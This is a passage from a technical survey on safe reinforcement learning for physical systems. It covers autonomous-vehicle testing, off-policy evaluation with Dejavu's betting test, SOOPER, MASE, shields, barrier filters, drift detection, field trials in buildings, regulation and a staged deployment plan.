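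In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. It passed the tests for 6 of 14 competencies. In simulation it collided in 79% of cases where someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and in 71% of cases where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary simulated miles would contain about 30 crashes, so accelerated testing is hardly needed for this program and is more useful for cars that approach human safety.

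The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is reassuring, but the simulator was calibrated with real crash statistics, and the agreement doesn't show that it can predict the crash rate of a driver that makes different mistakes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) notes biases in existing crash simulations, including biases in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often each kind of situation occurs.

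The test also revealed that the program stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault nobody had been looking for. The program's developers then fixed it. Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran a few trials on a physical track, mainly to show that the procedure is feasible there. A Tesla with driver-assistance software passed the tests for both competencies they tried.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from old records

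If a baseline policy is already running on the real system, engineers can use its records to estimate the cost that a new policy, the *candidate*, would incur there. They again use importance sampling, this time reweighting the agent's actions instead of other drivers'.

Suppose a baseline heats a house with a slow start on 80 mornings out of 100 and a hard start on the other 20. Slow starts cause 1 Kelvin-hour of discomfort and hard starts cause 4, so the baseline averages 1.6. The candidate would choose the slow start 40% of the time and the hard start 60%. Each recorded slow start therefore gets a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$, and each hard start a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$. The weighted average is

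$$\frac{80\times 0.5\times 1 + 20\times 3\times 4}{100} = 2.8,$$

which is the candidate's expected discomfort, although the candidate has never controlled the house.

With many decisions per episode, the weights multiply. If $\pi$ is the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate, the weight after step $t$ is

$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

and the candidate's cost is the baseline's average of $\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\,c_t$. Each cost needs only the weight up to the step at which it occurs. The costs and the transitions come from the real system, so errors in a simulator cannot bias the estimate.

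The method needs a baseline that sometimes takes the actions the candidate would take. A thermostat that always responds the same way to a given reading provides no information about other responses. As with any test, the engineer must also deploy the candidate with the same randomness it had when tested.

### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate can be too low by chance, so a deployment rule needs a confidence bound. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed *high-confidence policy improvement* (HCPI), which deploys a candidate only if a confidence bound on its performance passes a threshold. In the version that *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes, the algorithm trains a policy on part of the records and mixes it with the baseline in proportions from 0 to 100%. It then evaluates the mixtures on the remaining records and returns the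 one with the best lower bound.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if it proposes a policy below the required performance with probability at most $\delta$. It applies this term only to algorithms that use exact confidence bounds. Those that use Student's t-test or a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, are only "semi-safe" because their assumptions may be false, but they are popular because they need less data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), for example, uses a bootstrap to decide whether a new driving policy should replace the current one.

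The approximation is riskier for cost than for reward. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) points out that weighted returns often have a long upper tail, because most recorded episodes have small weights and a few have enormous ones. A sample that misses those few gives an estimate that is too low. Underestimating reward makes the algorithm too cautious, but underestimating cost makes a dangerous policy look safe. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies a t-test to safety before each release, so its guarantee depends on the approximation holding in the tail.

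Tangri and Calliess note that HCPI also requires the amount of data to be fixed in advance, and that its guarantee covers only one test at a time. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, 20 independent tests of unsafe policies have a 64% chance of passing at least one.

### How Dejavu tests a candidate

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, is meant to remove both limits. It takes candidate policies trained in a simulator, tests them on records from the real system and installs those that pass. Each installed policy stays frozen until another candidate replaces it. The simulator's quality affects how many candidates pass and how quickly, but not the validity of the test.

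The baseline is a policy known to be safe, or one that the engineer has tested on real episodes collected with that policy. A learning algorithm trains a candidate in the simulator, starting from the baseline and with a penalty for moving far from it. The agent may explore as optimistically as the engineer wants in the simulator, since the test doesn't depend on how the candidate was produced. But the test's guarantee holds only if nobody uses the current baseline's real data, or the results of tests on that data, to train or choose a candidate. An engineer therefore breaks the guarantee by correcting the simulator after a candidate fails the test and then testing the next candidate on the same data.

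Next, Dejavu gives each recorded episode a score,

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t,$$

where $H$ is the length of the recording. The clip $\rho_{\max}$ prevents a single episode from having an unlimited weight. No score can then exceed

$$w=\rho_{\max}\,c_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

The average score is an estimate of the candidate's cost. If the clip reduces any weight, the estimate may be too low, so the proof assumes that the clip never does so.

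To turn the scores into a decision, Dejavu uses a *betting confidence sequence*. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit $d$. After each episode, the capital changes to

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\left(1+\lambda_n\,\frac{d-X_n}{w}\right),$$

where the gambler sets the stake $\lambda_n$ before seeing the score $X_n$. Scores below the limit increase the capital, and scores above it reduce the capital. If the true average is at or above the limit, the game is fair or unfavorable, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.05$, a capital of 20 is therefore strong evidence that the candidate is safe.

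This guarantee holds for the whole sequence of bets, so the engineer can check the capital after every batch of episodes and stop as soon as it is high enough. Repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% confidence interval would push the error rate above 5%.

Tangri and Calliess state the promotion rule in an equivalent form. From the bets they compute an upper bound $U_n$ on the average score, and the candidate replaces the baseline if

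$$U_n+\frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\le d.$$

The second term is the most that the candidate could cost after the recording ends. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is only 0.004 for recordings of 1,000 steps, but 36.6 for recordings of 100 steps. (One of their tasks has 100-step episodes and a limit of 1.4, so no candidate could pass under the literal formula. They presumably counted no cost after the end of an episode.)

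If the candidate fails, the baseline stays in place and its records remain available for the next candidate. Dejavu can also reject a candidate early if the candidate is unlikely to pass within the data budget. This may rule out a good policy, but it cannot cause a bad one to be deployed.

### An error budget for unlimited updates

If each of infinitely many tests had the same chance of an error, an error would eventually be almost certain. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed lifetime error budget $\alpha$ into shares of $1/2$, $1/6$, $1/12$, $1/20$ and so on, which add up to 1. It gives each new baseline the next share and splits that share among the baseline's candidates. Each test's portion is its *test level*, the highest allowed probability that it promotes an unsafe policy.

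When a candidate passes, its test level goes to the next baseline's first test, because only the first unsafe promotion matters for the guarantee. Every promotion before it was safe, so the error allowance of those tests is still available.

With the lifetime budget of 7.5% that Tangri and Calliess used, the first test has a level of about 1.9%, and the capital must reach 53. If the first candidate passes, the next test has a level of 2.7%, and the capital must reach only 37. If the first candidate fails, the next test has a level of 0.9%, and the capital must reach 107. After a long run of promotions, the level approaches 4.8%, so the tests don't keep getting stricter.

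Testing the initial policy uses another 2.5%. The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that no policy Dejavu ever installs has an expected cost above the limit. A rule that tests each candidate separately cannot guarantee this for an unlimited number of updates.

### The experiments with Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on the running robot with a speed limit, the navigation task and the frozen lake, with 20 training runs for each. The "production" environments were altered simulators. In the lake task, for example, the agent's moves succeeded 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 50% in the training simulator. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a physical machine.

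The simulators were deliberately too optimistic, and the candidates trained with the same cost limit that applied in production. Any candidate that reached that limit in simulation was therefore unsafe in production and should have been refused. Only candidates that stayed far enough below the limit in simulation could pass.

| Method | Where it trained its policies | Test before deployment | Outcome in the altered simulators |
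|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Original simulator | Betting test on baseline records | Safe, with the highest reward of the safe methods |
| HCPI | Altered simulator, from baseline records | Fixed-size test on held-out records | Safe, but hardly improved |
| SPiDR | Randomized simulators | None | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | Altered simulator, by direct learning | None | Highest reward, frequent violations |

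The comparison with HCPI doesn't isolate the effect of the betting test. Dejavu trained each candidate on 4.1 million simulated steps, whereas HCPI made a single policy update from 64 baseline episodes and tested it on another 256. HCPI's candidates may have been little better than the baseline. SPiDR used no production data in the comparison, but that doesn't count the trials used to set its pessimism weight.

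"Safe" here means the methods stayed within the promised error rate in the experiments. These experiments support the theorem but cannot confirm its 10% limit, because even 20 runs without an unsafe policy would only bound the probability of one at 14%.

The proof's assumption about clipping did not hold either. Without clipping, the weights average 1. The share that remains after clipping, the *retained mass*, averaged 0.80 in the running task, 0.92 in navigation and 0.98 on the lake. If every step in the running task lost 20% of the weight, the score could underestimate the cost by up to 20, while the limit was 5. The true error was probably far smaller, because early steps count most and usually lose less weight, and the missing weight may not fall where costs are high. Still, the 90% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these runs.

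Dejavu also used a lot of production data, an average of 9.6 million steps per run for the running robot. Collecting that many steps would take about 44 hours at 60 decisions per second, the rate of the race car that learned with SBSRL, and 273 years at one decision every fifteen minutes, the rate in the Brussels house.

### How many baseline episodes a test needs

The test needs most data when the candidate's cost is close to the limit. Let the *slack* $s$ be the limit minus the candidate's average score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores and $\alpha$ the test level. If recordings are long enough for later costs to be negligible, the average number of episodes before promotion is at least

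$$2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\left\{\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right),\ \frac{w-d}{s}\right\},\qquad \kappa=\frac{2w-d}{2(w-d)}.$$

Take a clip of 5, a highest cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 10 and a test level of 0.05. The highest possible score is $w=5\times 1\times 100=500$. A candidate with a cost of 8 has a slack of 2, so the second term gives

$$2\times\ln 20\times\frac{500-10}{2}\approx 1{,}470$$

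episodes. If the scores have a standard deviation above about 31, the first term is larger and the test needs even more.

This number follows from how much the gambler can safely bet. A single episode could score 500, so the gambler must bet cautiously to avoid ruin, and an episode with no cost raises the capital by only about 1%. Even a perfect candidate needs almost 300 such episodes to turn 1 into 20. The table shows how the minimum grows as the candidate's cost approaches the limit. The last column uses a clip of 2.72, the value used in the experiments.

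| Candidate's cost (limit 10) | Slack | Minimum episodes, clip 5 | Minimum episodes, clip 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 294 | 157 |
| 5 | 5 | 587 | 314 |
| 8 | 2 | 1,468 | 784 |
| 9 | 1 | 2,936 | 1,569 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 5,872 | 3,137 |

A lower clip reduces the amount of data needed but discards more of the weight, which can make the cost estimate too low. Training with a stricter limit in the simulator is a safer way to save data because it gives the candidate more margin below the actual limit, although it reduces its reward somewhat.

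Whether collecting 1,470 episodes is practical depends on the system. A robot that completes an episode every minute would take about a day. A house with week-long episodes would take 28 years, although 300 similar houses could supply the data in about five weeks if they can be treated as independent samples of the same system. The baseline keeps control throughout, so collecting the data adds no risk to normal operation.

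### Why new behavior is hard to certify

A candidate that differs slightly from the baseline at every step can differ enormously over an episode. If it is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take each of 100 successive actions, the weight of the whole sequence is

$$1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800.$$

The candidate would produce this sequence 13,800 times as often as the baseline, so the baseline's records will probably contain no example of it. If they contain one, that episode will dominate the unclipped estimate. With a clip of 5, the weight reaches its maximum after 17 steps, and the estimate undercounts every later cost.

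Suppose the baseline sets a heat pump to 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the candidate averages 0.6 with the same spread. After 25 decisions, or about six hours, clipping the weights at 5 leaves only about 3% of the total weight. The records therefore contain almost no usable information about how the candidate would perform later in the day. If it made the house uncomfortable in the evening, the score would miss most of that discomfort.

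The test could then pass an unsafe candidate, because the weight removed by clipping lowers the estimated cost. Engineers can detect the problem by checking the retained mass, but the promotion rule doesn't include this check. They could add the largest possible clipping error to the cost bound, although in the running task that error alone might have exceeded the limit.

Dejavu reduces the problem by keeping each candidate close to the baseline. An average setting of 0.51 instead of 0.6 would retain about 95% of the weight after 100 decisions. A policy can still change a lot over many promotions if every intermediate policy is safe and passes its own test. But if optimistic exploration has found a completely different maneuver, such as a new way through a junction, small steps from the old maneuver may lead through dangerous ones. The baseline's records are then not enough to establish whether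 the new maneuver is safe, so somebody has to try it on the real system or rely on a simulator.

### What a passed test leaves open

Dejavu tests only the expected cost, so in the guarded maze it could promote a policy that takes the short path past the guard. A test for the probability of a bad episode would need a different score and would have the same difficulties with the weights.

The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent and start from the same distribution of states. A robot that returns to a starting area before each task nearly satisfies this assumption. A building runs without a reset, so a cold week leaves the walls cold at the start of the next one. Counting such weeks as independent overstates how much evidence the records contain.

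Finally, the system must not change. If the baseline's records come from autumn and the candidate takes over in winter, the test has estimated the candidate's cost in autumn. Tangri and Calliess do not cover systems that change or run without resets, which they leave to future work. Until a method exists for such systems, engineers who install a tested policy also have to monitor whether the conditions of the test still hold.

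## Letting an agent explore on the real system

Engineers can test every update to an agent that keeps learning on old records, as Dejavu does, but then the agent never tries an uncertain action on the real system. If the agent is to explore there, a safeguard has to keep it within its constraints, and engineers have to validate the safeguard rather than the policy. The safeguard must also keep working as the system changes, which was the fifth premise.

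### SOOPER: exploring with a safe policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called SOOPER. Three of the paper's authors also worked on ActSafe. SOOPER starts with a baseline policy, the *prior*, which comes from a simulator or recorded data and should be safe but may earn little reward. The agent explores optimistically and returns control to the prior when the predicted cost gets too high.

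The forecast comes from a critic that predicts the remaining cost if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the prior from then on:

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\bigl(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda_p\lVert\sigma(s_k,a_k)\rVert\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty of a learned model of the system, and the weight $\lambda_p$ turns it into an extra cost. At step $t$, the agent may carry out its own action only if

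$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The prior chooses the action if the agent's accumulated cost plus the discounted forecast for its next action exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent has accumulated a discounted cost of 6 by step 20. If the forecast for its next action is 4, the sum is $6+0.82\times 4=9.3$ and the agent may proceed. If the forecast is 6, the sum is 10.9 and the prior chooses instead.

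Between real episodes, the agent trains in its learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would switch to the prior, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would still have earned. If the prior would earn 12 from that point and a detour that never triggers the switch earns 15, the agent learns to take the detour. A bonus for uncertainty draws it towards informative actions. The new data reduce the model's uncertainty, so the forecasts fall and the agent needs the prior less often.

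The bonus affects which actions the agent proposes but doesn't appear in the switching rule. As long as the forecasts are correct, more optimism makes the prior intervene more often but doesn't raise the permitted cost. However, the bonus and the forecast use the same learned model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a separate check on a learned policy is effective only if its failures are sufficiently independent of the policy's. If SOOPER's model is wrong about a bend in the track but its estimated uncertainty there is low, the same error affects both the planner and the check.

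### What SOOPER guarantees, and what it achieved

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode. As with the other guarantees on expected cost, the cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit. The total shortfall in reward over $N$ episodes grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the system. The average shortfall is therefore guaranteed to shrink to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows slowly. ActSafe's proof covers the reward of only the final policy.

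The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, smooth dynamics with known constants, a calibrated model and a safe prior. It also prescribes the pessimism weight:

$$\lambda_p=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_x})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost per step, $n_x$ is the number of state variables and $\beta$ sets the width of the model's margins. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n_x=6$, $\beta=2$ and a noise level of 0.1, the weight is about 6,800. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add 6.8 to the cost of every step, and the prior would almost never give up control. The researchers chose the weight themselves for the experiments and replaced the theoretical model with an ensemble of neural networks, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their results.

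In simulation, the researchers trained priors with SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement among simulators, and then continued learning in simulators with altered physics. On five tasks with five runs each, SOOPER's cost, averaged over 128 episodes, stayed within the limit throughout learning. It also stayed within its limits when the researchers added noise of up to 0.25 to its actions, which range from −1 to 1, although the theorem excludes such noise.

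The hardware tests used one remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires while the agent made 60 decisions per second. In five runs that started from a prior trained in simulation, the agent roughly doubled the prior's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Wendl and colleagues repeated the five runs with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and the agent again met the constraint. These are among the few results in which an agent explored optimistically on a physical machine under a cost limit, but they come from a small car on a test track that the researchers could reset after every episode.

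The prior also guides the agent's exploration. In a simulated task with a small target, agents that learned their exploring policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. An agent that started from the prior but could only brake in an emergency stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### If the prior is unsafe

Suppose a prior policy has a safety cost of 4 per episode in the simulator but 12 on the real machine, and the limit is 10. At first the forecast cost is too low, and the agent explores as if it could always return to safety. As real data come in, the forecast rises above 10. The rule then rejects nearly every exploratory action and gives control to the prior, which itself breaks the limit. A more accurate model makes this happen more consistently, because the rule can only choose between exploring and following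 the prior.

An engineer could add a check that blocks any episode whose forecast exceeds the constraint limit. But early in training, even a safe prior policy may fail this check, because the forecast includes a large margin for uncertainty.

The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the prior is safe in every system within a stated distance of the simulator, and that the real system is one of them. Simulated data can't show how far the real system is from the simulator. The prior therefore needs its own test on the real system before exploration begins, with the full number of trials that rare failures require.

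Training the prior on real records avoids the simulator's errors, but some policy has to produce the records. For the second race car experiment, the simulator-trained prior drove the car to collect them. In a building where a conventional controller has run for years, suitable records may already exist.

### Stopping the agent before it acts

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, check each action before the agent takes it. Their algorithm, MASE, estimates an action's immediate cost as $\mu(s,a)$ with a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$, and allows the action only if

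$$\min\{1,\ \mu(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\}\le b,$$

where $b$ is the most that this step may cost and 1 is the highest possible cost. If $b$ is 0.3, an action with an estimate of $0.10\pm0.05$ passes, while one with $0.05\pm0.40$ does not. One version of MASE then picks the allowed action with the highest optimistic reward.

If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop and starts a new episode. It also receives a penalty for the action that led there, and the penalty is larger when the cost estimate is more certain. If the margins are valid, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, no step exceeds its threshold. This is stricter than SOOPER's guarantee, which applies to an average.

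MASE needs no model of where actions lead, because the agent can stop whenever it has no safe action left. But the stop must work safely from every state. A household robot can perhaps freeze where it stands, but a car in the fast lane or a drone in the air can't. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that stops may require expensive human help, and they leave learning how to return to the start for future work.

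MASE was tested on a grid and on two tasks from Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety Gym it kept every episode within a limit of 20 but ended with less reward than the methods it was compared with. Each unsafe step counts as 1 toward that limit, so the check forbids nothing until less than 1 of the allowance is left. Ignoring discounting, the robot may therefore take about 20 unsafe steps before MASE intervenes.

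### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a *shield* that either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. To identify unsafe actions, the shield needs a model of how actions change the safety-relevant state.

Suppose a robot may have at most a 5% probability of ever causing damage. An action leads to the middle of a room, where the remaining risk is 1%, or to the edge of the stairs, where it is 20%. If the data suggest that the robot ends up at the stairs 10% of the time, the total risk is

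$$0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.20=2.9\%,$$

and the shield allows the action. But if the data are also compatible with 30%, the risk could be 6.7%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields that assume the worst compatible probabilities and would block the action. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates could violate the safety requirement. The robust ones were safe and became less restrictive with more data.

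The shield's guarantee holds with high confidence both during and after learning, provided that the samples come from the system the shield protects. A simulator could also supply the data, but the shield would then inherit the simulator's errors. If no policy can keep the risk below the threshold from the starting state, no valid shield exists. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield while the agent learns, which means collecting some data on actions that the current shield forbids.

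### Barrier filters

For cars and robots with continuous movements, engineers often use a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter changes the agent's action as little as possible so that

$$h(\hat x_{t+1})-m\ \ge\ (1-q)\,h(x_t),$$

where $\hat x_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state, $m$ a margin for prediction errors and $q$ the fraction of the remaining distance that the system may use up in one step. Let $h$ be the distance to a wall, with $q=0.1$ and $m=0.05$ meters. A car 2 meters from the wall must have a predicted distance of at least 1.85 meters after the next step. If predictions never overstate the distance by more than 5 centimeters, and the filter always finds a suitable action, the car never reaches the wall.

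A filter can protect even a poor policy. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving agent averaged between 7 and 29 collisions in four traffic scenarios, and a filter prevented all of them. A filter can also work when its model is moderately wrong. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduced the friction to 70% of the value the filter assumed. The vehicle was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts without the filter and on 1 with it, though this difference could be due to chance ($p=0.07$).

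Larger errors require larger margins, which may leave no action that satisfies the filter's condition. With a margin of 0.7 meters, a car half a meter from the wall would need a predicted distance of 1.15 meters one step later, which its motor can't achieve. Many filters then use *slack*, meaning that they accept a violation but penalize it, so the limit is no longer hard, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the filter's model was so inaccurate that an ordinary Lagrangian agent was safer at a similar return. The filtered agent regularly entered the unsafe region, where the filter can no longer certify safety.

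A filter can also make a system go around in circles, drift away without bound or come to rest in the wrong place, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*.

| Safeguard | What it must know | Result of a wrong model | If no safe action remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Plausible dynamics and a safe prior | It switches too late, or needlessly early | The prior acts, whether or not it is safe |
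| MASE | An upper bound on each action's immediate cost | It allows an unsafe action | Emergency stop, which must itself be safe |
| Shield | Probabilities of moving between safety-relevant states | It allows too much risk | No valid shield exists |
| Barrier filter | The next state, within a margin | The system may leave the safe region | The filter fails or accepts a violation |

An optimistic explorer seeks out uncertain actions, so it is more likely than a cautious agent to find the unsafe ones that any of these safeguards wrongly allows.

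### Drift and expired certificates

Even a correct safeguard describes the system as it was when the data were collected. Equipment wears gradually. If a heating policy has an average cost of 8, the limit is 10 and wear raises the cost by 3% a month, the policy exceeds its limit in the eighth month. Seasons also change the system, but they recur, so an engineer can keep separate records for winter and summer. New residents can change the system suddenly, and they may also change what counts as harm. If a family with a newborn moves in, a temperature that the cost function treats as comfortable may no longer be acceptable.

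*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) shows how a filter's margin can be certified during operation and why the certificate doesn't last. The method uses the same kind of bet as Dejavu. In the paper's example, the engineer wants evidence that a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted in fewer than 10% of steps. The bet's capital starts at 1 and grows by 5% after each step without such a surprise. Each surprise cuts the capital by 45%, which cancels the growth from about 12 good steps. If the first 62 steps pass without a surprise, the capital exceeds 20, which is enough for a certificate at the 5% error level.

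A robot that makes 60 decisions per second could earn this certificate in about one second on a straight track, before it reaches the first bend. The certificate only shows that the risk was below 10% at some point in the past. Trakas and colleagues therefore certify a lower risk than they need and assume a bound on how much it can rise afterwards. With the same bet, certifying 5% instead of 10% takes 122 good steps. They also assume that a known, larger margin is always safe, so the filter can use it until a smaller one is certified.

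To detect drift, engineers can bet the other way, that surprises have become too frequent. Suppose the safeguard allows for surprises in 5% of steps. The capital is multiplied by 2.9 after a surprise and by 0.9 otherwise, and an alarm sounds if it reaches 100. If the true rate is 5% or less, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most 1%. If a fault raises the rate to 30%, the alarm sounds after about 20 steps, or five hours for a controller that acts every fifteen minutes.

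This alarm gets slower the longer the system has worked well. After 100 steps without a surprise, the bet's capital is almost gone, and the same fault takes about 60 steps to detect. Restarting the bet every day solves this but causes up to three or four false alarms a year.

Prediction errors usually reveal a fault sooner than costs do. If worn brakes raise a car's collision rate from one in 10,000 trips to one in 1,000, the first collision may take a thousand trips, but from the first trip each stop is a little longer than predicted. But small errors do not prove that the model is valid, as *Physical AI* warns, because the system may not have been in the situations where the model fails. Neither prediction errors nor costs show that the residents' needs have changed, so engineers also have to count complaints and manual overrides.

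An alarm helps only if the fallback still works. A worn heat pump may be too weak for the old controller as well, and SOOPER's prior was safe on the machine before it changed. The fallback therefore needs regular tests, even if nothing has triggered it for months.

### What field trials have shown

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of the studies they examined on learning controllers for buildings had tested one in a real building. It also describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues, in which a simulator-trained agent ran a real building's cooling for two months. The agent improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. The trial is encouraging evidence about transfer from a simulator, but it doesn't show whether an agent can be trusted to explore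 on the real system.

The clearest example of exploration in working buildings comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the two sites were a university campus's cooling plant and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The agent learned from existing records. During operation, it discarded actions it predicted would break a constraint. It then chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, except when it occasionally explored, guided by its uncertainty. If no actions remained, it handed control back.

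The two trials alternated between the agent and the usual controller and found energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Judging the agent's safety requires knowing how often it broke a temperature limit, which energy savings do not show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also describes the trials as falling short of a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's better-known data-center cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because its controller may have used conventional predictive control.

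The agent in the Indiana house kept learning but never explored to gain information. SOOPER and SBSRL did explore under a cost limit, but only on small race cars. The Michigan tests on full-size cars covered finished driving programs rather than learning agents.

These trials show that an agent can learn on real equipment under close supervision, where a failure causes an evening of discomfort or damages a toy car. They don't support any claim about rare harm.

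### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators mostly handle continued learning by asking the maker to define the permitted changes in advance. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43 exempts changes caused by continued learning if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

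The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission. The FDA's December 2024 guidance covers both automatic and manual updates.

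The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses only models that are frozen at approval, not those that keep learning in operation, in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024.

For automated driving, the standard UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also calls for indicators that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold on the road. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a sensor misreading an unusual scene, and monitoring after release.

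An optimistic explorer is hard to cover in a plan of predetermined changes, because nobody can list in advance the policies it will try. The maker can still specify the prior, the switching rule, the range of permitted actions and the alarms. It can then show that the system stays within its limit whatever the agent proposes, which again means testing the safeguard.

### From simulator to wider use

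Engineers can order their tests so that each stage exposes people to more risk only after the previous stage has removed a reason to expect harm.

| Stage | Evidence it adds | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shifted simulation, with the agent learning under altered physics, delays and faults | Whether the safeguard holds when its model is wrong in known ways | The cost exceeds the limit under any change the engineer considers plausible |
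| 2. Hardware tests with nobody at risk | Whether the fallback works on the real machine and real outcomes lie within the predicted ranges | The fallback fails, even once |
| 3. Passive running beside the incumbent controller | Prediction errors with real users, sensors and seasons | Errors exceed the margin more often than the safeguard allows |
| 4. Limited authority | Costs that the agent's own actions cause in normal use | The cost or error alarm sounds, or a user reports harm |
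| 5. Wider use | Rare events and slow drift | Any stage 4 alarm sounds, or the equipment, users or season go beyond what earlier stages covered |

The second stage should begin with testing the fallback, because every later stage relies on it. Engineers should trigger it from the worst states they can safely create, such as full speed just before a bend, and not only from a standstill.

Running the agent passively is cheap and can last a whole year, but it can't show what the agent's proposals would have done. If the agent would have started heating at four in the morning and the old controller started at six, nobody finds out how warm the house would have been with the earlier start. The only way to find out is to give the agent limited control. At first, it might adjust the old controller's compressor setting by up to 0.05, on a scale from zero to one, and only on mild days. Engineers can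 then widen the range in one direction at a time, so they know which change caused a problem.

Stopping the agent should require much weaker evidence than letting it continue. Suppose the limit is 10 Kelvin-hours of discomfort per week and the house suddenly averages 25. A betting test that multiplies its capital by 1.75 after each such week needs six weeks to pass 20 and confirm the violation at the 5% level, which is longer than the family should have to wait. If the engineers return control after the first bad week and the cause turns out to be a broken window, they have lost only a few days of energy savings.
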